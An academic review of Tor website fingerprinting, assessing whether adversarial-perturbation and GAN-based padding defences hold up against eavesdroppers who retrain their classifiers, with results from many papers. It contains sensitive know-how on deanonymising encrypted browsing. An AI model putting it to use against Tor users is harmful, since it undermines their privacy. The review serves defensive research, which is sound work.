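# Whether adversarial-learning defences against traffic fingerprinting hold up against adaptive attackers who use generative models

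## How traffic fingerprinting works and who moves last

Website fingerprinting means working out which website a person is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. It is a form of traffic analysis, an older practice in which military listeners drew conclusions from who was transmitting, when and how much, even when they could not break the cipher. Encryption hides the content of a web page but not the number, direction or timing of the packets that carry it. These vary with the page's images, scripts and styles, so a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into labelled categories) can learn to tell pages apart.

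Most of the research concerns Tor, a volunteer-run network that people use to browse without letting any one party link them to the sites they visit. Researchers have proposed many defences that disguise Tor traffic by adding dummy packets or delaying real ones. Newer defences use machine learning, either computing a disguise that will fool a neural network or having another neural network generate it. Whether such a disguise works depends a good deal on what the eavesdropper can do after seeing it.

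### What the eavesdropper sees

A Tor client sends its traffic through a circuit of three relays, called the guard, the middle and the exit. The client wraps the data in layers of encryption and each relay removes one. The guard therefore knows the user's network address but not the destination, and the exit knows the destination but not the user. Tor also cuts the data into cells of 512 bytes each, so packet size, which is informative on an ordinary connection, gives away little here. What remains is direction and time. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, write a page load as a sequence of pairs:

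w = [(t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂), …, (t_N, d_N)]

A trace is a sequence of pairs (tᵢ, dᵢ), where tᵢ is the time packet i passed the observer and dᵢ is +1 if the packet was leaving the user and −1 if it was arriving. A run of packets in the same direction is a burst. The order and length of bursts stay fairly stable from one visit to the next, which makes them useful for recognition.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) sets out the usual threat model, in which the eavesdropper is local and passive. Local means that he has access only to the link between the user and the guard, and passive means that he records packets but does not change, delay, drop or decrypt them. He could be someone on the same wireless network, a workplace administrator, an internet provider, a network operator further along the path, or whoever runs the guard. All of them can already see the user's address, so they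 only need to work out the destination.

An internet provider sees one encrypted connection with traffic from all of the user's open tabs mixed together. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) point out in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* that a guard's operator can separate simultaneous page loads. Each cell reaches the guard with a circuit number, and Tor Browser uses a different circuit for each site in the address bar, so the operator only has to filter by that number. Clients also keep the same guards for months. However, Tor's Conflux feature now spreads one stream over two circuits, typically with different guards. Each guard then sees only part of the page load, while the internet provider still sees all of it.

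### Training a classifier and scoring it

The eavesdropper first picks the sites he wants to detect, called the monitored set, and visits each many times through his own Tor client. He records the traces, labels each with its site, and trains a classifier on them. He then records the victim's traffic and uses the classifier to label it. He needs no labelled traffic from the victim because all the training data comes from his own browsing.

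Early attacks used features that researchers chose by hand. The first one against Tor recognised only 3% of page loads among 775 sites because it relied on packet lengths, which Tor makes uniform. Better features raised that to 55% on the same data in 2011. Sirinam and Juarez then trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along the sequence of +1s and −1s and combines what they detect into larger patterns. Their attack, Deep Fingerprinting (DF), identified the right site for 98.3% of page loads among 95 sites and is still a common yardstick. The best results for undefended traffic in the survey by Cui and colleagues are slightly higher, at 99.2% for a compact network called TinyWFP and 99.34% for LRCT, which combines recurrent, convolutional and transformer layers.

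These percentages come from closed-world tests, in which the user visits only sites the attacker has trained on. They measure accuracy, the share of traces labelled correctly. Random guessing among 95 equally common sites would score about 1%. Real users also visit other sites, so closed-world results are mainly useful for comparing methods and as an upper bound on what an attack can do.

In the open world the user may visit any site, and the attacker has trained on the monitored sites plus a sample of others. He must now also decide whether a trace belongs to a monitored site at all. Four counts describe how that goes: monitored traces that he flags (true positives, TP) or misses (false negatives, FN), and unmonitored traces that he flags by mistake (false positives, FP) or correctly passes over (true negatives, TN). From these come the standard measures:

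- true positive rate, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of visits to monitored sites that the attacker detects. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare those visits are.

Shadbeh and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that undefended Tor traffic is exposed outside the laboratory. They ran a guard relay, collected real users' traffic without addresses or destinations as the unmonitored background, and added monitored page loads of their own. With ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one, and training and test traffic from different networks, the 2018 DF classifier reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. At those rates, it would identify 922 of 1,000 monitored visits, and about 42 of its 964 alarms would be wrong. An earlier study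 by Cherubin and colleagues, also with real Tor traffic, had found the attack effective only for small monitored sets. Shadbeh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier training method, which took its labels at an exit relay. Only the domain is visible at an exit, so different pages of one site were merged into a single class. A practical attacker could avoid this handicap by labelling his own page loads. The monitored visits in the newer test still came from automated browsers, not people, so some uncertainty about real use remains.

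A defence has overheads as well as a score. If |w| is the traffic volume of the original trace and |w′| that of the defended one, bandwidth overhead is (|w′| − |w|) / |w|. Adding 500 dummy cells to a page load of 1,000 cells gives a bandwidth overhead of 50%. Time overhead is (t′ − t) / t, where t and t′ are the times at which the original and the defended load finish. In *SoK*, a re-evaluation of nine defences, Mathews, Holland and colleagues classify a defence as low-overhead if it stays under 50% in bandwidth and 25% in time. They add that the time figure probably understates the effect on users, because padding can congest the network.

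Two collections of traces recur in tests of defences, and they pose rather different problems.

| | DF | BigEnough |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored sites | 95 | 95 |
| Pages per site | 1 (the home page) | 10 subpages |
| Loads | about 1,000 per site | 20 per subpage, 200 per site |
| Monitored traces | about 95,000 | 19,000 |
| Unmonitored traces | 40,716 sites, one load each | 19,000 home pages |

Sirinam and Juarez collected DF for their attack of the same name. *DeTorrent* (Holland, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the crawl used ten machines to visit each of the hundred most popular sites 1,250 times, in batches, and that filtering reduced the set to its final size. DF suits an attacker with plenty of data. Mathews and colleagues gathered BigEnough between November 2021 and January 2022, once for each of Tor Browser's three security settings. Ten different pages represent each site in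 BigEnough, so a site's traces vary more than in DF, and the classifier has a fifth as many traces per site to learn from. The best attack on undefended BigEnough traffic at the default setting reached 95.1% accuracy. The same accuracy under a defence therefore means different things on the two datasets, and Mathews and colleagues warn against comparing figures across datasets directly.

### Adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

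Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change people would barely notice in an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same altered image, called an adversarial example, could mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the way networks add up many weighted inputs. If each of n inputs moves by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. When n is large, the sum changes a lot even though no single input has changed visibly. To find the harmful direction, they computed how the network's error J responds to each input and took the sign, which gives the perturbation η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). On handwritten digits, this raised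 one network's error rate to 89.4%. They then used adversarial training, in which a network of the same kind learned from altered digits with the correct labels, and its error on such digits fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, which indicates that the network needed training on the actual perturbations to gain much resistance to them.

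A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into fake data, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given item is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares them to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and making the generator's output harder to detect. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of item x under the real and the generated data. The generator does best when it matches the real data exactly, and this output is then one half for every item. The convergence proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, but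 in the paper's experiments the discriminator took only one training step per round. A trained generator has therefore done well against one particular discriminator, which doesn't show that it would do well against every other. In traffic work, a generator can produce padding schedules or entire fake page loads, and an eavesdropper can train one too.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Let x be a trace, y the site it came from, and D(x) the same trace after a defence has altered it. Many defences draw fresh random numbers for each page load, so D(x) may come out differently every time. Let f₀ be a classifier whose owner trained it on undefended traffic before the defence existed. A fixed test measures

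A_fixed = Pr[ f₀(D(x)) = y ],

the chance that the old classifier still names the right site. An adaptive test asks for the best that any classifier f could do on the same defended traffic:

A_adaptive = max over f of Pr[ f(D(x)) = y ].

The second number can never be lower than the first, because the maximum is taken over a set of classifiers that includes f₀. The gap between them depends on the defence and can be more than 90 percentage points. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) applied a standard image-perturbation method to Tor traces. The accuracy of DF fell from 98% to 3%, but it was 97% once DF had trained on perturbed traces.

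The maximum is a definition, and no experiment computes it. Researchers train a handful of classifiers on defended traffic and report the best, which gives a lower bound. High accuracy after retraining therefore settles that a defence has failed against that attacker, on that data. Low accuracy is harder to read: the defence may have removed the information, or the classifier may have been too weak, or short of training data, to find it. (One minus the true maximum is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach.)

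Attackers can also adapt to different degrees, and some recent work reports these separately. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), which studies traffic from internet-connected devices, tests five attackers. The first trains only on clean traffic. The second learns from traffic under a single fixed configuration of the defence. The third, the main defence-aware attacker, trains from scratch for each defence on both clean traffic and traffic from that defence. The fourth tests whether the third's success carries over to fresh random draws. The fifth starts with clean traffic and updates step by step as defended traffic arrives. A drop in the first attacker's accuracy alone would be little evidence of how the others perform.

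### Why the eavesdropper moves last

Testing a defence against adaptive attackers is fair here because real eavesdroppers can adapt easily. A Tor defence has to run on ordinary users' computers, which in practice means open-source code that anyone can download. An eavesdropper can run that code on his own page loads, whose labels he knows, and collect as much labelled defended traffic as he wants. He does not learn the random numbers that a user's software drew for a particular visit, but he can learn the distribution they came from. Mathews and colleagues base their whole evaluation on an attacker who "always acts last" and trains on samples from the same generator and parameters that the defender uses.

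In image recognition, the classifier's owner is usually the one under attack. He has to put a model into service, and people who want to fool it can then study it and shape their inputs to suit. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) observe that this order favours whoever perturbs the inputs, because the classifier's owner must commit first. Much of the appeal of adversarial traffic defences came from the image literature, where proposed protections against adversarial examples kept failing. But the perturber had the last move in those cases, so the failures are poor evidence about traffic fingerprinting, where the perturber has to publish his method before the classifier's owner responds.

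Facial recognition also has a case where the perturber moves first. Tools such as Fawkes let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a recognition system trained on the altered pictures would fail to recognise them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated this in two ways. A model trainer could run the public tool on other faces and train a network to recognise people despite the alterations. He could also wait for a better model. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model released in March 2021. The parallel with traffic is imperfect, since Fawkes corrupts the training data and a traffic defence alters the data that the classifier must label. But the user cannot improve the disguise on a recorded trace, just as he cannot on a scraped photograph, and the eavesdropper can keep the trace until he has a better classifier.

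Holland and colleagues state that a defence has to stay unpredictable to an attacker who has trained on its output, because the attacker is not a static model at which one can aim a perturbation. Cui and colleagues conclude that most defences have been tested only against static attack models, trained before deployment, and that the results may be overly optimistic. Their conclusion is a judgement rather than a count of studies, and the DeTorrent and Mockingbird evaluations both let the attacker retrain. For other defences, the published accuracy is often that of f₀, which doesn't show how much protection would remain after the attacker retrains.

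## Perturbations aimed at a fixed classifier

Besides failing against a retrained classifier, Mockingbird is impractical because it needs the whole trace before it can compute a disguise, and a browser cannot predict which packets will arrive. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) removed that requirement by computing perturbations ahead of time, without reference to the page being loaded, so that software could apply them to live traffic packet by packet. Later papers abbreviate the method as BAP or BANP, and three of them report new tests of it against attackers who retrain, so there are good figures for both A_fixed and A_adaptive.

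### How a blind perturbation works

The perturber starts with a trained classifier f₀ and a sample S of traces, which he can collect by browsing the sites himself. Nasr and colleagues first assume that he knows the classifier's architecture and weights. He then trains a generator G, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 500 units, to solve

max over G of E_z [ Σ_{x∈S} ℓ( f₀(M(x, G(z))), f₀(x) ) + R(G(z)) ]

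From the inside out, the terms are:

- z is a random input between 0 and 1, and G(z) is the perturbation that the generator produces from it. The trace x is not an input to G, which is why the perturbation is called blind.
- M is the remapping function. It applies the perturbation to x and returns a sequence that a real connection could carry.
- f₀(x) is the label that the classifier gives the clean trace, and f₀(M(x, G(z))) is its output for the perturbed one.
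- ℓ is the classifier's loss, which is large when that output disagrees with that label.
- Σ adds up the loss over all traces in S, and E_z averages over the random draws. A single perturbation therefore has to work on many traces, and most values of z should yield one that works.
- R scores the perturbation on further statistical requirements.

In each round of training, the program draws a z, perturbs a batch of traces, measures the classifier's loss and adjusts G to raise it. The weights of f₀ never change, so the formula does not model any response from the eavesdropper.

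The remapping function M enforces rules that apply to packet sequences but not to images. A program can change each pixel of an image separately, but it cannot remove a real packet without breaking the connection or make the gap between two packets negative. Inserting a dummy packet at position i also shifts every later packet by one position. To alter directions, the generator outputs one number for each position in the trace. M takes the α positions with the largest absolute values and inserts a dummy packet at each, outgoing if the number is positive and incoming if it is negative. To alter timing, M scales the added delays so that their average stays within a limit μ and their standard deviation within a limit σ. Gradients cannot be computed through the insertion step in the ordinary way, because a packet is either at a position or not, so Nasr and colleagues wrote an approximate gradient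 for training.

R is meant to make the delays look natural. A discriminator, as in a GAN, learns to distinguish the generated delays from samples of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and describes ordinary network jitter.

Researchers in image recognition had already computed "universal" perturbations, single patterns that make a classifier mislabel most images. Nasr and colleagues preferred a generator because it performed better and because each z gives a different perturbation. They generated 5,000 perturbations against a related traffic classifier and found that they differed from one another but harmed it about equally. They argued that an opponent therefore could not list the perturbations and train against each. But an eavesdropper who has the generator doesn't need a list, because he can draw as many examples from it as he likes.

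The conference version, *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), describes an implementation called BLANKET. It runs as an add-on to Tor on the user's computer and on a bridge, an unlisted relay that serves as the entry to the network. The computer and the bridge exchange parameters over a separate channel. In this version, Nasr and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that use deep neural networks.

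### Results against a classifier that stays fixed

Var-CNN, the main target for website fingerprinting besides DF, combines two convolutional networks, one for packet directions and one for packet times, with a third network for summary statistics. It labelled 93% of clean traces correctly in these experiments. With perturbed directions only, Nasr and colleagues obtained the following:

| Dummy packets inserted (α) | Bandwidth overhead as published | Traces that Var-CNN mislabelled |
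|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.04% | 80.3% |
| 500 | 11.11% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 66.66% | 99.0% |

Inserting as few as 20 dummy packets made Var-CNN mislabel 76.1% of traces. Timing changes worked about as well. Delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds made Var-CNN mislabel 96.6% of traces, or 91.5% if the delays also had to resemble natural jitter. DF was somewhat more robust to small changes, but inserting 500 dummy packets still made it mislabel 91.8% of traces.

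The overheads in the table are probably too low for typical pages. They match the formula α / (5,000 − α), which treats every trace as filling the 5,000 positions the classifier reads. Many page loads are much shorter, so the same number of dummy packets increases their traffic by a larger percentage. When Holland and colleagues inserted 2,000 packets per load on the DF dataset, they measured an overhead of 90.2%.

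Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the perturber has to know which network the eavesdropper uses. They computed perturbations against DF and applied them to a network by Rimmer and colleagues that has a different architecture. On traces that both networks had labelled correctly before perturbation, the second network made 85.9% as many errors as DF with 500 insertions and 96.5% as many with 1,000. The perturber therefore does not need to know the exact network. But both networks had trained on the same undefended traces, so the experiment tested a change of architecture but not of training data.

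### Adversarial training in the original paper

Mathews and colleagues write that the original work fails to account for adversarial training. That is too harsh, because Nasr and colleagues spent a section on it. They adapted three protections from image recognition and designed a fourth, in which the eavesdropper trains for one pass through his data, generates blind perturbations for every combination of source and target site, adds the perturbed traces to his training set, and trains again. They tried this with DF, whose accuracy on clean traffic was 92%:

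| Dummy packets inserted (α) | DF without adversarial training | DF with the tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% |
| 100 | 28% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 24% |

The tailored training did at least as well as the three borrowed methods at every perturbation strength. Nasr and colleagues concluded that it helped but still failed against strong perturbations. They also concluded that it lengthened training by orders of magnitude, which would make it impractical for larger models, and left more efficient countermeasures to future work.

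Later attackers did far better with less effort, most likely because of what they trained on. In the original experiment, the eavesdropper did not know what kind of perturbation he would face, so he spread his training over all of them. In the retests, he could train against the generator that the users run. It is also possible that the 24% comes from perturbations recomputed against the hardened classifier. The paper does not specify this, but that is the usual way to test robustness in image recognition, and it would have let the perturber adapt after the eavesdropper had finished training.

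### Three retests with retraining

Mathews and colleagues began with the original procedure. They trained Var-CNN on undefended BigEnough traffic, optimised a generator against it, and confirmed that the perturbed traces defeated it. They then departed from the procedure by training a new classifier on the generator's output. This classifier reached 89.6% accuracy, 5.5 points below the best attack on undefended traffic. At Tor Browser's two higher security settings, it reached 90.1% and 93.1%. In the open world, the retrained attacker had 99% precision and 99% recall.

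The defence's overhead was large relative to those few points. With the settings its designers suggest, it added 20% to total traffic and 411% to total loading time. Some of that time is padding after the page has finished, which a user would not notice, but the timing generator also delays many real packets.

Mathews and colleagues argue that the eavesdropper could obtain the generator, because the client and the bridge both need a copy and the defence can only operate at scale if anyone can download it. (Whether users could keep some part of a perturbation secret is a separate matter.)

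*Surakav*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, includes a brief open-world simulation in explaining why its own defence uses a different design. The perturbations lowered the attacker's true positive rate by over 94% when the attacker had trained only on undefended traffic, but by 4% when the attacker had trained on defended traffic. This is the cleanest comparison of the three retests because it gives figures for both attackers in the same set-up.

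Holland and colleagues allowed the defence much more padding. They inserted up to 5,000 dummy packets per page load on the BigEnough dataset and 2,000 on the DF dataset, and added no delays. The attacking classifiers were DF and Tik-Tok, a variant of DF that also receives packet times.

| Retest | Dataset | Attack | Bandwidth overhead | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
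| Mathews and colleagues | BigEnough | best attack tried | 20% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| Holland and colleagues | BigEnough | Tik-Tok | 94.4% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Holland and colleagues | BigEnough | DF | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Holland and colleagues | DF | Tik-Tok | 90.2% | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| Holland and colleagues | DF | DF | 90.2% | 98.1% | 86.8% |

The largest drop is 11.3 points, for the DF attack on the DF dataset. An eavesdropper would choose Tik-Tok instead, which lost only 3.3 points on the same traffic, probably because the real packets kept their original timing and Tik-Tok could use it.

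Holland and colleagues also tested FRONT, which was much more effective than blind perturbations at almost the same overhead, so the perturbations' budget was evidently not too small. FRONT scatters a random number of dummy packets over the page load, mostly near its start, and involves no adversarial optimisation. On BigEnough, where both defences added ninety-odd per cent extra traffic, FRONT brought a retrained Tik-Tok down to 42.4%.

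The retests are independent of Nasr and colleagues but not entirely of each other, because Holland, Oh and Hopper worked on both the *DeTorrent* paper and the re-evaluation by Mathews and colleagues. Two of the three papers also proposed rival defences. Still, Gong and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern.

### Why retraining recovers the site

A classifier divides the space of possible traces into regions, one for each site, separated by decision boundaries. A perturbation succeeds against f₀ when it pushes a trace across one of f₀'s boundaries, but the eavesdropper can train a new classifier with different boundaries.

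Suppose there are two sites and the eavesdropper looks only at the number of packets. Site A loads in about 100 packets and site B in about 120, so his classifier puts the boundary at 110. A defence now adds 15 dummy packets to every load. Site A now takes about 115 packets, so the old classifier labels every visit to it as B, and its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%. But site B now takes about 135 packets, so the two sites are still 20 packets apart. A classifier trained on padded loads puts its boundary at 125 and separates the sites as well as before.

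Real traces have thousands of dimensions and the generator's output varies with z, so the recovery is not always complete. If the defence in the example added a random number of packets from 0 to 60, the two sites would overlap and some of the confusion would remain after retraining. Blind perturbations produce this kind of random variation only as a by-product, because the objective rewards G for raising the loss of f₀ and not for making two sites look alike.

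In one of the original results, Nasr and colleagues used 1,000 insertions and a favourable choice of target to make a fixed classifier assign every trace to the same wrong site. The classifier's output then reveals nothing about which site the user visited. This could happen without the traces becoming more similar, and the high accuracies after retraining indicate that they had not. Mathews and colleagues separately estimated how much information the perturbed traffic still carries, and their estimates agree with this.

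To protect users from an eavesdropper who adapts, a designer would have to choose G to lower the accuracy of the best classifier anyone could train on its output. This is harder than fooling a fixed classifier, and letting the classifier retrain while G is learning does not automatically achieve it. Holland and colleagues found that a generator rewarded only for the opponent's misclassifications tended to move traces just across the current boundary. The opponent then adjusted and the gain disappeared, so the researchers changed the generator's goal.

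### Deep Fingerprinting Defender

Deep Fingerprinting Defender (DFD), by Abusnaina, Jang and colleagues, has a similar history but a far simpler mechanism. It inserts dummy packets inside bursts to try to disrupt the patterns that a neural network has learned. Because the length of the current burst can't be known in advance, DFD uses the length of the previous one to decide how many packets to add. If the previous burst had ten packets and the injection rate is 50%, it adds five. It can do this for outgoing bursts only or in both directions. DFD doesn't compute perturbations from a classifier's gradients, and Mathews and colleagues class it as random padding, although the paper's subtitle calls it "adversarial learning-based".

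In the main experiment, on the DF dataset, a convolutional network trained on undefended traffic mislabelled 86.02% of traces when the injection rate on outgoing bursts was 100%. The bandwidth overhead was about 14%.

Mathews and colleagues reran DFD on BigEnough with the simulator's default settings, which lengthen each burst by a random 25% to 75%, and trained Tik-Tok on traffic with the same settings. It reached 94.2%, less than one point below the best result on undefended traffic, while the defence cost 54% in bandwidth. They give two reasons for the discrepancy:

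1. The original attacker had trained on traces in which every burst grew by the same fixed percentage, and then faced traces in which the percentage varied. A real eavesdropper would know the range and train on all of it.
2. The original attacker ignored timing. DFD does not delay real packets, so their timing remains available to an attack such as Tik-Tok.

They add that DFD leaves the outline of a page load intact, since long bursts stay long and short bursts stay short.

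The mismatch in training probably accounts for most of the gap, because Abusnaina and colleagues had come close to the retest's result without any timing information. Mathews and colleagues describe the original results as under 15% accuracy for any attack, but this omits the DFD paper's test of what it calls a defence-aware adversary. In that test, Abusnaina and colleagues trained the convolutional network on DFD traffic with rates of 15% for the client and 25% for the server, and it identified 97.37% of traces. When they changed the rates to 25% and 100%, the same network's accuracy fell to 12.25%, and they concluded that a rate that updates automatically would keep users safe.

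But the network had never seen the new rates, so changing them only made the adaptive attacker a fixed one again. An eavesdropper with the software could train on many rates at once. The retest by Mathews and colleagues did roughly that for rates between 25% and 75%, but not up to 100%.

Two other results suggest that a fixed classifier's errors are a poor measure of a defence. When Abusnaina and colleagues used an injection rate of just 1% in both directions, the network mislabelled 65.07% of traces, and a rate of 25% raised this only to 67.77%. One extra packet in a hundred can hardly hide a website, so most of these errors must come from the brittleness of the network. Ordinary padding can apparently also reduce a fixed classifier's accuracy to a few per cent. WTF-PAD, an older defence that fills quiet gaps in the traffic with dummy packets and was not designed to fool neural networks,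 lowers DF's accuracy to 3%, according to Nasr and colleagues. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained a similar network on WTF-PAD traffic from the same dataset, it reached 97.94% accuracy.

### WF-GAN

In 2020 Hou, Gou and colleagues, in *WF-GAN*, used a GAN to produce perturbations for Tor traces. They first rewrote each trace as a list of burst lengths, so that adding dummy packets became simple addition, and divided the 95 sites of the DF dataset into a source group and a target group. The generator takes the complete burst list of a source-site trace and outputs the number of dummy packets to add to each burst. It trains to minimise

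L_G = L_adv + α·L_fake + β·L_dist

L_adv is large when a fixed classifier still ranks the correct site first, and L_fake is large when a discriminator can distinguish the padded trace from the traffic of target sites. L_dist is the total amount of padding. The weights α and β set the balance between the three terms.

DF mislabelled roughly 90% of the padded traces with a source group of up to 35 sites, and the reported overhead was 5% to 15%. When Hou and colleagues trained the generator against a weaker classifier than the one it would face, the success rate became less stable but still reached 80% in many configurations. Once trained, the generator perturbs a trace in a single step, whereas Mockingbird must search for a perturbation for each one.

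Gong and colleagues object that the generator needs the full trace, including the last burst, before it can decide how much to pad the first. The last burst does not exist yet when a real page starts to load. A stored trace from an earlier visit might work instead, but pages change, so someone would have to keep stored traces current.

Hou and colleagues note that recent attacks can recognise defended traffic by learning from labelled examples of it, but they tested WF-GAN against a DF classifier trained only on the original traces. WF-GAN's discriminator does learn during training, but it classifies traces by whether they belong to the source or target group, not by site. A generator could therefore fool it completely and still leave every source site recognisable. How WF-GAN would perform against an attacker trained on its output is unknown.

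## Perturbations that rely on secrecy or randomness

An eavesdropper can train against any disguise he can reproduce, so several later designs try to keep him from reproducing theirs. In Mockingbird and AdvTraffic, he knows everything except the random numbers the software draws for a particular visit. Dolos and Adversarial Website Adaptation (AWA) add a secret he does not have. TrapFlow instead plants misleading patterns in the traffic he trains on. The designers all claim some resistance to retraining, but their tests differ greatly in what the attacker had seen in training.

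### Random targets instead of gradients

The standard image technique that failed once DF retrained was only a preliminary experiment in the Mockingbird paper. Rahman and colleagues designed Mockingbird itself in response to that failure. They reasoned that gradient methods tend to move traces along the same paths every time, which a retrained classifier can learn. Mockingbird moves each trace towards randomly chosen traces from other sites instead. It treats a page load as a list of burst lengths b₁, …, bₙ and works in rounds:

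1. Draw a pool of random traces from other sites and take the nearest one as the target.
2. Lengthen burst i by −α · ∂D/∂bᵢ wherever this is positive, where D is the distance to the target and α sets the step size. Bursts shorter than the target's grow, and the others stay as they are.
3. Check the result with a trained classifier, the detector. Stop once it assigns the trace to another site and its confidence in the original site is below 1%.
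4. If the trace has almost stopped changing and the detector still recognises it, draw a new pool and carry on from there.

The detector determines when to stop but doesn't affect the direction. This seems to matter, because a hybrid that combined parts of Mockingbird with the image technique also failed against retraining. Rahman and colleagues assume that the attacker has the software and trains on its output, but doesn't know which targets the software selected for a given visit.

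Rahman and colleagues report higher accuracy for the retrained attacker in the latest version of their paper than in an early one. The early version gave 29% to 57%, and its abstract mentioned only the 29%. The latest abstract gives 42% to 58%, and the conclusion gives a maximum of 62%, which was Var-CNN's score. In the latest version, 29% appears only in a tuning experiment where the detector and the attacker used the same network, a set-up that Rahman and colleagues call overly optimistic. Accuracy also depended on the source of the targets. DF reached 42% when the targets came from the monitored sites and 58% when they came from elsewhere, and Rahman and colleagues treat the second case as the more conservative estimate. The bandwidth overhead was 58% in both cases.

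Mathews and colleagues list 62.0% for Mockingbird and cite the paper on the Tik-Tok attack, but they did not rerun Mockingbird. The figure is identical to Var-CNN's in the Mockingbird paper, so it is probably the same measurement and not evidence that a later attack beat the original results.

Two groups with rival defences reran Mockingbird and let the attacker retrain. The best attack reached 31% in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) and 33.3% in *AdvTraffic* (Liu, Dani and colleagues, 2022). These attacks were weaker than the one that reached 62%, so 62% remains the figure to judge Mockingbird by. That figure counts only the attacker's first guess about a single visit. In the same tests as the 62% result, the right site was among Var-CNN's top two guesses 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also simulated an eavesdropper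 who watches five visits to one site and keeps only the sites that appear in the classifier's top ten every time. When Mockingbird used targets from outside the monitored set, this method left only the correct site in 36% of cases and eliminated it in 20%.

The practical objections are more serious. Because Mockingbird needs the whole trace in advance, Rahman and colleagues suggest that Tor servers could distribute recent reference traces from which each client would compute a disguise. Shan and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one trace gave only 18% protection to a second trace of the same site, in a small sample of ten pairs for each of ten sites. Rahman and colleagues' proposal differs somewhat from this test, because it would pad each live burst up to a planned length. But according to Mathews and colleagues, a relay cannot tell when a burst of real packets has ended.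 An implementation of Walkie-Talkie, an older defence with the same requirement, had to wait for a time-out after every burst, and these delays accumulated.

### A generator that resists one retrained classifier

Liu and colleagues adapted four image techniques to burst lists, keeping a perturbation wherever it lengthened a burst and setting it to zero everywhere else. Three of the techniques (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD) compute a perturbation for each trace from a classifier's gradients. The fourth, AdvGAN, trains a generator against a fixed classifier and a discriminator, much as WF-GAN does, but the generator in this version takes only random numbers as input.

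| Technique | DF trained on undefended traffic | DF trained on defended traffic | Bandwidth overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.7% | 92.4% | 22.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.7% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 7.9% | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| AdvGAN | 1.9% | 10.2% | 23.0% |

DF's accuracy on undefended traffic was 95.0%. The first three rows follow the familiar pattern, but the last is a striking exception. The retraining looks fair within its limits. Liu and colleagues trained DF on correctly labelled traces from the same generator that produced the test traces, so the attacker lacked only the random draws. They used 460 traces for each of the 95 sites in the DF dataset, cut each trace to 512 bursts, and ignored timing.

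Still, the generator may not have removed the information. Liu and colleagues say their approach shares its main idea with blind adversarial perturbations, which retrained attackers overcame, and they do not explain why theirs should fare so much better. They also tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as the attacker. It reached 80.5% on undefended traffic but only 7.2% on traffic from the PGD variant, even after retraining. DF identified 88.5% of traces from that variant, so the LSTM missed information that was still there. DF may also have missed information in the AdvGAN traffic.

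The open-world results are even weaker evidence. The retrained attacker detected at most 1.4% of monitored visits under AdvGAN, but only at most 4.6% under WTF-PAD in the same set-up. WTF-PAD is a weak defence, and Mathews and colleagues list 96% recall at 98% precision for an attack on WTF-PAD traffic from the same collection. Because the retrained attacker missed nearly all monitored visits even under WTF-PAD, its low detection rate under AdvGAN is little evidence that AdvGAN is a stronger defence.

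In the paper's own ranking, only Dolos does better than AdvGAN. But Liu and colleagues could not get the code for Dolos or DFD, so they copied the figures for both from the original papers. The 12.3% they give for DFD appears to come from the test in which the attacker had trained on the wrong padding rates. AdvTraffic's code is public, so others could try Tik-Tok or Var-CNN on its output.

### A secret held by the user

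Dolos, the system that Shan and colleagues propose, borrows the adversarial patch from image recognition, a pattern that misleads a classifier when someone adds it to almost any picture. In Dolos, a patch is a sequence of dummy packets that the user's software computes in advance for one website and inserts as the page loads. Like a blind perturbation, it does not depend on the trace. To protect visits to a site W, the software picks a different site T and solves

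p = argmin over p of E [ ‖ Φ(Π(p, x, s)) − Φ(x′) ‖ ], with |p| no larger than a set budget

x is a trace of W, x′ is a trace of T, and s is the schedule for where the dummy packets go. Π inserts patch p into x according to s. Φ, the inner part of a trained neural network, turns a trace into a list of features. The patch therefore makes the features of W's traces resemble those of T's in a network of this kind.

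The secret combines the user's private key with a number that changes over time and, optionally, a value for the website. It determines which T the software picks from a pool of 400,000 sites and how long the patch is. To make the patch harder to spot, the software also scatters it randomly through the trace in blocks of ten packets and, on each visit, reverses the direction of a random 20% of the dummy packets.

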